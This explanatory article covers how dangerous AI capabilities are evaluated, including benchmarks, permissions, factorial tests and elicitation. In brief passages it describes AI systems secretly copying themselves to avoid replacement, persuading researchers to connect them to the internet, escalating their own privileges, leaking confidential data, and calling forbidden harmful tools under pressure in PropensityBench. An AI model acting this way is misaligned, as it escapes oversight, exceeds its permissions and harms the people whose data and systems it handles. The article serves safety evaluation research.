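# Measuring Dangerous AI Capabilities with Realistic Tools and Permissions

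## What a capability evaluation measures and what static benchmarks miss

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone produce a pathogen. AI developers run these tests on their own models, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run others, and specialist testing firms work with both. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which protections.

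The simplest tests give a language model a fixed list of questions and count the right answers. More elaborate ones give the model a computer, a goal and several hours to work. A language model by itself only produces text, and how much harm that text can do depends on the tools the model can operate, what the operator lets it change, how much computation it may use, and the people who are helping or resisting it. A fixed list of questions leaves out almost all of these factors.

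### The basic terms

A system's *capability* is what it can do, under stated conditions, if someone directs it to and it tries. If a model usually produces a working exploit when a tester asks for one and supplies a compiler, it has that capability under those conditions. *Propensity* is what the system tends to do when nobody directs it to do it. A coding assistant that copies passwords out of a file nobody mentioned is showing a propensity. A system can have a capability and no propensity to use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains.

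A *scaffold* is the software around a language model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. For example, it might pass the model's commands to a terminal and feed the output back. An *agent* is a language model inside a scaffold, such as one that reads a bug report, edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity given to the system for affecting the world, such as a connection to a company's mail server. A *permission* is what the system may do through an affordance. For example, an agent might be allowed to read the mail but not send any.

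A *threat model* describes who would cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. For example, a criminal with no technical training might use a chatbot to write ransomware and then attack a hospital with it. A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed answers, run the same way for every model. A multiple-choice virology exam is a static benchmark, and so is a fixed set of hacking puzzles, even if the model gets a terminal to solve them with.

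### What it means to say that a model can do something

The definition of capability depends mostly on the words "if it tries, under stated conditions." Harding and Sharadin explain them in detail in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, drawing on a long philosophical debate about what people mean when they say someone is able to do something.

In their example, a tester wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester must choose some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Vases from another dynasty would be weaker evidence. The tester must also fix background conditions such as the light in the room, the time Kevin gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up. For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt, the procedure for sampling its output, any content filter and any tools. *A Conceptual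 Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) adds the inference budget, meaning the tokens, time, money and number of attempts the model may use.

A model that reliably gets a task right in some set of conditions may still be unable to do the task. Kevin might have memorised the label on every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the worn vases from the well-preserved ones when the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case he scores well but cannot detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across test items: if the model's output is best explained as directed at the task, then the output succeeds at the task.

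"Directed at the task" stands in for trying, and it does not require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose checking whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. For example, a model instructed to reply 57 to every question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will still reply 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24, so it was not adding. An evaluator who follows this account runs many items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. If few remain, the evidence is weak.

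On this account, a safety evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds. Showing that the model lacks the capability would require ruling out every set of conditions, including prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet, so a negative result holds only for the conditions the evaluator tried. The account also separates a model from the product built on it. If a perfect content filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would lack the capability, but the model alone would still have it. Which of these matters depends on whether an attacker can access the model without the filter.

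Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful acts, a single success may be cause for concern. An average success rate can hide such successes, so *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports both the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in three runs (its ceiling) and the share it solves every time (its floor). An agent that always solves six tasks in ten and never the other four could have the same average as one that solves nine in ten some of the time. An attacker who can easily retry should prefer the second. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes between capabilities that are absent, partly present and robustly present. A single percentage seldom shows which of these applies to a model.

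### Two tests of dangerous knowledge

A static benchmark fixes one definition of doing the task in a dataset and a metric. According to Harding and Sharadin, this means that evaluators need not write new test items each time, and that different groups can be confident they are measuring the same thing, so small improvements between models become visible. Such tests are also cheap to run once someone has paid to write them. They are the only practical first pass for a government office that wants to compare thirty models.

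The best-known test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it partly because developers' own tests were private, manual and confined to a few scenarios. Specialists wrote threat models, such as the stages of a cyberattack from reconnaissance to what happens after a break-in, then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, because publishing a list of the dangerous facts would help attackers. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study how to remove knowledge from models, lists 3,668.

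According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. A model that scores high is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP is in effect a screening test, and a high score is a reason to investigate the model further.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes it as a measure of how well a model can troubleshoot complex virology protocols. Such troubleshooting takes the sort of judgement people acquire by watching experiments fail. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and outperformed 94% of expert virologists,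 and that the best score on the test rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025.

A result like o3's supports the claim that, given a written description of a failed experiment, the model often diagnoses the problem better than a specialist does. It is still wrong more than half the time. Part of the work has also been done already, because someone has noticed the fault and written it down. Only trials with people in a laboratory can show whether a novice with the model's advice could get the experiment to succeed.

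### How a score and a capability come apart

*Construct validity* is the match between a test and what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. Construct validity includes ecological validity, which is how closely the test resembles the setting where the system will operate. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test *sound* if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and *complete* if every output that meets the goal passes. An unsound test makes a system look more capable than it is, while an incomplete test makes it look less capable.

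Some WMDP questions can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. In the same study, a small model, gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them when the researchers left out the question. In the cybersecurity part, a question's wording can reveal its answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a question about the purpose of a setting named "max_len", which is to set a maximum length.

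A model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not necessarily cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that if the model reconstructs the question from the answer options and then answers it, it has used some of the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

Contamination also inflates scores, because a model may repeat answers from memory if the test items were in its training data. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. New test items avoid this problem, but the items in a fixed, public benchmark don't stay new for long.

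Static benchmarks also miss whether a model can act on what it knows. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's model scores above 85% on tests of general security knowledge, but Amazon also runs practical hacking challenges and brings in expert attackers to work in realistic environments. A multiple-choice exam cannot show whether a model notices that a command has failed, works out why and tries something else. Success in one environment also doesn't guarantee success in another. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that in one altered environment, all 13 agents tested could no longer solve some tasks they had solved before.

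Errors that understate a model's capability worry safety evaluators more, because they produce false reassurance. Refusals are the clearest example. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its open-weight model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. If the model refused a tester's dangerous tasks at that rate and the tester marked each refusal as a failure, it could score no more than about 11%, however much it knew. On Harding and Sharadin's account, refusals are not attempts and should not be counted. Refusals also undermine the one inference that WMDP was designed to support, that a low score indicates a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues themselves note that hostile prompts can get past refusal training.

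### How fast the cyber tests filled up

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. In cybersecurity, the clearest record of saturation comes from Cybench, a set of 40 challenges taken from past capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a version in which the agent works in an isolated environment with a command line and Python, and a program compares its submission with the hidden string. Cybench is a static benchmark, but it is far more practical than WMDP.

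*CT0* (2026) traces two years of results on 33 of the challenges, during which the best systems went from solving under 20% to above 80%. A model named alias3 solved 28 and GPT-5.5 solved 27. These runs had generous limits, with three attempts per challenge and up to 300 interactions, 245 minutes of computing and $40 of spending per attempt. Even on a fixed set of challenges, the score depends on the conditions of the run. When *CT0* splits the same benchmark into 171 guided subtasks, with one attempt at each and a small budget, the strongest reference model gets 56.1%. *CT0* stresses that this figure is not comparable with the earlier results.

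The choice of models matters as much. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Cybench pass rates of 17% to 27% for four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, and uses them to draw a conclusion about the limits of frontier models at professional-level security work. The results in *CT0* contradict that conclusion, and the low scores were evidence only about the four models tested.

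Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the field, with models reaching top scores within months on tests meant to last for years. In July 2026, Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a security company that sells AI-run attack testing. He said Armadin's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. His claim is partly advertising, but he did not treat the scores as proof of danger. He said the field was very far from measuring "whether this thing can, in a real environment, do something dangerous."

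Saturation is also uneven. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a review from August, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym, but at only 25 on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 35 with six. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that in live contests the best agents still struggle with new mathematical cryptography, custom program logic and bugs that depend on timing. So harder static tests remain possible. A saturated test is still useful as a floor, since a model that fails it is behind the leaders, but it can no longer show how far ahead the leaders are.

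### Why answers to a questionnaire do not predict what an agent does

Some static tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In a hypothetical example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model reads in a few sentences that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in the same position would have to piece these facts together from a stream of chat messages about lunch, an email about a software update, a fire-safety policy and a directory of files. Such tests aim to measure propensity rather than capability, but static tests of capability have the same problem.

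Both the inputs and the available actions differ, since the questionnaire offers a few options while the agent can chain together its own commands. The agent also sees the result of each step and adapts, and its scaffold supplies memory and prompts it to plan. The questionnaire would be valid only if behaviour stayed the same across all these differences.

There is evidence that results from testing a bare model do not carry over to agents built on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. They also cite a scaffold that raised the share of o1-preview's solutions scoring above the human median in a set of machine-learning contests from 13.6% to 59.1%. Much of this evidence comes from models that are two or more years old, and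 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call it preliminary. They consider it an open question whether questionnaire answers generalise to agents, and put the burden of proof on those who rely on them. Testing one agent instead of the bare model would not fully meet that burden either, because customers with API access can build scaffolds that the model's developer has never seen.

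## Specifying the model, tools and permissions under test

A capability test measures a whole *configuration*, meaning the model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions, safeguards and inference budget. Suppose a company runs two coding agents on the same model. One can only read the company's code repository, and the other can also push changes to it. Only the second agent could plant a backdoor, so the company would learn little about that risk from testing the read-only agent.

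### What an evaluation report should state

To judge whether a result applies to a particular product, a reader has to compare the tested configuration with the product's, item by item, which requires at least the following details.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, and any extra training | Developers update models without renaming the product |
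| Scaffold | System prompt, the loop that feeds results back, the number of agents | A better scaffold can raise the score with the same model and tools |
| Tools | Each tool, its name and description as the model sees them, and whether it is real or simulated | Agents may react to a tool's name, or notice that a website is fake |
| Read and write permissions | What the agent can read, create, change, delete or send through each tool | Reading a file and publishing it are very different risks |
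| Credentials | Accounts, passwords and keys that the agent holds or could find | A forgotten administrator key can turn read access into write access |
| Network access | None, a list of approved sites, or the open internet | An agent on the open internet can download attack tools |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between steps and sessions, and which documents it can search | A manual can make up for knowledge the model lacks |
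| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and monitors were active | A blocked run is weak evidence about ability |
| Inference budget | Tokens, time, money and attempts | More attempts mean more chances to succeed |

The report should also state how the operator enforces each limit on the agent's permissions. If the mail server rejects every outgoing message, the agent no longer has permission to send email. If the prompt only tells the agent not to email customers, it still has permission and the operator is relying on it to obey. When an agent sends no emails in the second case, the tester learns something about its obedience but not whether it could have sent one.

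The specification includes prompts and searchable documents because text can give a model a skill it lacks. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, November 2023) gives the example of a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks on its own. If its system prompt contains the documentation for hacking software, the model may learn to use that software. The paper therefore proposes auditing the *system*, meaning the model plus its prompts and the databases it retrieves text from, and recommends new audits when these change.

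Evaluators have not settled on a common way to test or report agents. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks of how safely agents behave, found inconsistent threat models and incompatible metrics, and proposed minimum reporting standards. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks cover different risks, such as carrying out harmful requests and obeying instructions hidden in a web page. But these results give little reason to expect the safest model on one benchmark to come first on another.

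### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Whether a system can do something depends on which tools one imagines it having. Sharkey and colleagues use three terms to keep the possibilities apart:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot saved in cold storage is absolutely capable of chatting, even though nobody has loaded it.
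- *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. A model that could browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual capabilities plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. Their example is a model like GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator.

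Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities. Giving the system a new tool enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set.

Reachable capabilities matter most when a tester relies on isolation. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system whose only link to the outside is a terminal for talking to researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it can persuade a researcher to connect it to the internet, whatever it could do online was reachable from the start. A test that scores only what the agent does with its initial tools would not measure this. To measure reachable capabilities, a tester has to put affordances the agent could obtain into the environment, such as a password in an old file or a simulated employee who can grant access, and give the agent time to try to get them.

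Absolute capabilities are much harder to determine because they depend on "any hypothetical set of affordances". Even a system that can only press a button could launch a missile if someone wired the button to one. No tester can try every affordance that somebody might supply, so a failed test is again little evidence about conditions that weren't tried. Testers can instead measure contextual capability in a configuration with more affordances than the planned release, and treat the result as a lower bound on absolute capability.

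### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, write about loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively manage or stop an AI system. They argue that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would cause this, at what level, or how several capabilities would combine. They therefore focus on the deployment context, affordances and permissions, which an operator can decide today.

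The *deployment context* combines the environment with the use. A military might use one AI system to transliterate archive documents and another inside a targeting system. The two share an environment, but only the second is a high-stakes deployment. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions in high-stakes settings to have worse consequences, which spread before anyone can respond, but they do not claim that malfunctions are more likely there. Context also changes how much a test result matters. Carro and colleagues point out that the same measured ability to classify things matters differently in healthcare than in recommending entertainment.

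An agent needs both affordances and permissions to act. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an agent that can read a social media site may lack permission to publish there, and even with that permission it couldn't publish without access to the site. An agent can also use some affordances to gain others. For example, one that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges, so its reachable capabilities go well beyond its contextual ones.

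For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs it, considering every action it would allow, and then cutting permissions to the minimum. This is the principle of least privilege from computer security. The scheme is meant for limiting deployed systems, but evaluators can use it too. The deployment context helps them decide which harms to test for, and they can switch the affordances and permissions on and off.

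### Measuring what a permission adds

To find out how much a permission contributes to an agent's performance, a tester can hold the model, scaffold, budget and task fixed, then run the agent with different combinations of permissions. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Testing two permissions takes four groups of runs, with neither permission, only the first, only the second, and both.

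Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester instructs an agent inside a simulated company to get a planted customer record to an outside mailbox. One permission lets the agent query the customer database, and the other lets it email people outside the company. The tester runs the test 100 times in each of the four conditions.

| Invented success rates | Cannot email outsiders | Can email outsiders |
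|---|---|---|
| Cannot query the database | 0% | 4% |
| Can query the database | 3% | 71% |

In the 4% of runs, the agent finds the record quoted in an old email. In the 3%, it pastes the record into a calendar invitation that goes to an outside guest. Someone who tested each permission by itself would see almost no risk and might approve both. If the effects simply added up, the agent with both permissions would succeed 7% of the time. The *interaction* is the amount by which the real result exceeds that sum:

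interaction = both − database only − email only + neither = 71 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 64 percentage points

With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 10 points. With 10 runs in each, it would be more than 30 points, which is narrow enough to detect an effect this large but too wide to detect one of 15 points.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) explains why approving permissions one at a time can fail. In the paper, capabilities include tools and API calls. A security team might draw a diagram with an arrow from each capability to whatever it makes available by itself. Such a diagram can't show that two capabilities produce a third only in combination, unless the team adds an artificial node for the pair. Suppose an agent could leak data only if it can both query a database and email outsiders. The team would have to think of that pair as a separate item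 before it could see the danger.

A new tool usually comes with text that explains how to use it, and Sharkey and colleagues note that such text affects what a system can do. If the tester adds the tool and the text at the same time, their effects can't be distinguished. The tester can separate them by showing the agent the same tool descriptions in all four conditions and having the server return an access error wherever the permission is off.

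How much a permission matters also depends on the task. Database access that hardly matters for stealing one record might matter a lot for fraud, so the tester needs a separate set of runs for each harm in the threat model. With an information-theoretic measure of how much a permission widens an agent's options, the tester would not have to choose tasks, but the measure would not show which harm the permission makes possible.

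### Office agents that could read secrets and send email

The AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore built configurations much like the one in the invented example, but nobody told the agents to steal anything. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reported in June 2026 on three agents carrying out 12 routine tasks. Most of the permissions were the ones an ordinary employee would have:

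- Agents for staff onboarding could search company files, query a database and send email, and for one task they also had a calendar.
- Agents for customer support could query order or support records and send email.
- Agents for software work had tools for code repositories, files and databases, and could publish to other platforms.
- An agent for booking flights controlled a web browser and a calendar, and handled a passport number and a card number.

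The institutes deliberately placed irrelevant and sensitive data where the agents would come across it. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting with an outside firm and circulates a summary of the previous meeting. The internal notes mention that the company may sue that firm. The agent can read the notes and email the firm, and it has to decide for itself what to leave out. In another task, a pushy customer asks for supplier details and prices that the agent is not allowed to reveal.

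Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and some for handling data safely. A language model judged each run against them. If an agent never sent an email, the criteria about the email's contents did not count, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would look perfectly safe.

The two institutes built separate test environments, and each ran every model ten times on every task. Between 16.7% and 58.3% of Singapore's runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In Korea's runs, the range was 15.0% to 35.0%. Agents met about 74% to 94% of the individual correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, so many runs failed because of a small number of slips, but a single slip can be enough to disclose a password. In Singapore's runs of the pushy-customer task, two of the three models met every correctness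 criterion but had no fully safe runs.

The comparison between the institutes shows why the checklist is necessary. On Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment and 21 of 60 in Korea's. Nearly all of its runs were fully safe in both environments, so the drop came from doing the tasks less correctly. The other two models' rates changed by less than four percentage points. Singapore's simulated user talked to the agent directly, while Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. Singapore limited runs to 60 steps and Korea to 150 messages, and Korea connected some tools to live services. Because all of these conditions changed at once, the results don't show which of them caused the drop.

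Baek and colleagues identify the models only as A, B and C, so readers cannot match the results to a product. They also gave the agents a single set of permissions for each task, so an operator can learn from the study that agents with these permissions leak data during ordinary work, but not how much less they would leak if they could not email outsiders.

### Offering an agent a dangerous tool that does nothing

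Giving an agent a working tool for enhancing a pathogen would be reckless, so testers have to give it a fake one to see whether it would use the real thing. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) does this in 979 scenarios across cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, the agent has a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool. One harmful tool, for example, forcibly escalates the agent's privileges to reach some logs.

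The agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool, and its instructions state that either would complete the job. They also forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying system. If the agent does not call the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve messages from increasingly senior people, who increase the pressure with, for example, shorter deadlines or larger financial losses. The 5,874 tasks cover six kinds of pressure. Each run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or the messages run out, and the score is the share of tasks in which the agent called the harmful tool.

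This measures propensity because calling the harmful tool takes almost no skill. The tool needs no inputs, and the simulation supplies the expertise in biology or hacking that the model may lack. If one model calls the tool more often than another, the difference is unlikely to be due to a greater ability to cause the harm. A high score is also no evidence that the model could cause the harm without the tool. In a factorial permission test, by contrast, the tester tells the agent to do the harmful thing and measures whether it succeeds.

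Before any pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool in about 2.2% of scenarios, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, chose it in about 57.8%. Under pressure, the average across models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept their functions and warnings the same, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A report that omits the tools' names therefore omits a detail that can nearly quadruple the result.

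The benchmark is better suited to comparing models, or conditions such as tool names, than to estimating how often a model would misuse a dangerous tool in real jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% in a test where the forbidden tool was the only one that worked, the agent had as many as 156 turns, and a single call to that tool counted as misuse. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

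### Are there too many configurations to test?

Ten permissions that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. Three scaffolds and five inference budgets raise that to 15,360 configurations, and testing has to start again with each new model version. This is a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. One success is enough to demonstrate a capability, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that showing what a system tends to do requires at least a representative sample of settings.

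However, most of the 15,360 configurations will never exist. A tester can begin with the tools and permissions that the operator plans to give the agent, then add whatever an attacker in the threat model would bring, such as their own accounts and software. If two email programs allow the same actions, testing one will often be enough. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework, likewise analyses agents by actions such as running code, searching the internet and modifying documents, rather than by specific tool.

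Testers can also save work by starting with the most permissive configuration that is likely to occur. If a well-elicited agent fails there, it will probably fail with fewer permissions too. Extra tools sometimes distract an agent, though, so a few smaller configurations are worth checking. If the agent succeeds, the tester can remove the ten permissions one at a time, which takes only ten more groups of runs. In the invented example, removing either permission in the dangerous pair cuts the success rate from 71% to 4% or less, so these runs identify the pair. This method can miss permissions that substitute for each other. If the agent has two ways to send data out, removing either one changes little, and the tester has to remove both to see the effect.

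Sampling configurations works best when the operator controls which ones are used. An operator who hosts the model can block untested combinations, and ruling out one on-or-off permission halves the number of combinations left. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing a system before any expansion of its affordances and releasing it in stages, starting with trusted evaluators. However, an agent with fewer permissions is less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen the limits over time.

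The reply is much weaker for models whose weights are public. Anyone can attach new tools to such a model, remove its safeguards and grant it whatever permissions they control, so the planned deployment rules out very few configurations. Sharkey and colleagues would allow developers to release weights only if they can demonstrate that the model is safe. Behavioural tests alone cannot meet that standard, because they cover only a sample of configurations and so give only a lower bound on what someone else could get the model to do.

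## Capability elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a system to show the most it can do. A tester who asks a model once to find a flaw in a program may get a refusal, a vague list of things to check, or a wrong answer that the model could have corrected by running the program. A criminal would probably reword the request, connect a debugger and try again. If the tester stops at the first answer, the result depends on the tester's effort as well as the model's ability.

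The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what better elicitation would have shown. Testers can't observe it directly because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would be. Instead, they compare weaker and stronger elicitation of the same model on the same tasks, and the difference in scores is the minimum gap left by the weaker elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. The light elicitation therefore left a gap of at least 29 percentage points.

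### Putting the methods on one scale

In roughly increasing order of cost, testers can reword the prompt, add worked examples, supply better tools and scaffolds, make repeated attempts, raise the inference budget or fine-tune the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared many such methods by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

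Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and 55% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need training compute C′ to reach 55%, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the calculator raises the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would.

Davidson and colleagues compared results from other people's papers rather than running their own experiments, and often could calculate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so they put the gain at more than 20.

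| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each run, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Worked examples | A few solved problems in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
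| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Scaffold | An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Attempts with selection | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning | Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | The same |

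These figures are now out of date. For instance, many current models reason step by step without a special prompt, so testers gain less by asking for it. Davidson and colleagues also had little confidence in any single estimate, and a large gain on one benchmark can coincide with no gain on another. More broadly, they found that people who could not afford to train a leading model could afford to improve one. They therefore suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

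### Prompts and worked examples

Rewording the prompt changes only the text the model receives. It can fix failures in which the model misreads the task, answers too quickly or adjusts its answer to the wrong reader. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who used only that introduction would have underestimated those models.

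A prompt can also supply the ability the tester meant to measure, for example by including a manual on how to hack software. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to draw out what it knows, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

Worked examples help when a model could do the task but produces the wrong kind of answer. If a tester wants terminal commands and the model keeps writing explanations, putting three solved tasks in the prompt will often fix the problem. Testers need worked examples most with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

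### Tools and scaffolds

Tools fix failures in which the model has a sensible plan but cannot carry it out or check it, such as guessing the result of a long calculation. Scaffolds can help a model that loses track of a long task, for example by making it write a plan before it acts.

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, measured how much post-training improves an agent's performance. It ran agents built on GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's fine-tuning raised the success rate from about 5% for the raw model to about 30% for the version released in June 2023. METR put this increase at 26 percentage points, which is comparable to its best agent's gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

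METR then reworked the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate by only another 8 points, to about 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that evaluators should start from a model that someone has already fine-tuned competently, and that large gains beyond that point are not easy to get. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and few of its tasks involved dangerous capabilities, where developers may have left more room for improvement. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a tester can easily lower a score by accident.

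More recent measurements disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Starace tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked in three scaffolds:

- In the simplest, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- In another, the model first writes a complete plan without using any tools, and then carries it out.
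- The most elaborate has separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress.

On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most on the harder questions.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and if those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct agents also had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may account for part of the difference. METR (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Neither outperformed METR's default scaffolds in measurements of how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. A tester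 therefore can't assume that a more specialised scaffold is better, and has to try several on the tasks at hand.

### Repeated attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that makes a mistake early in one run may avoid it in the next. Running the agent again can therefore succeed where the first run failed by chance.

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a tester has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

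pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose that 3 of 10 attempts succeeded and the tester wants to know the chance of success within 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

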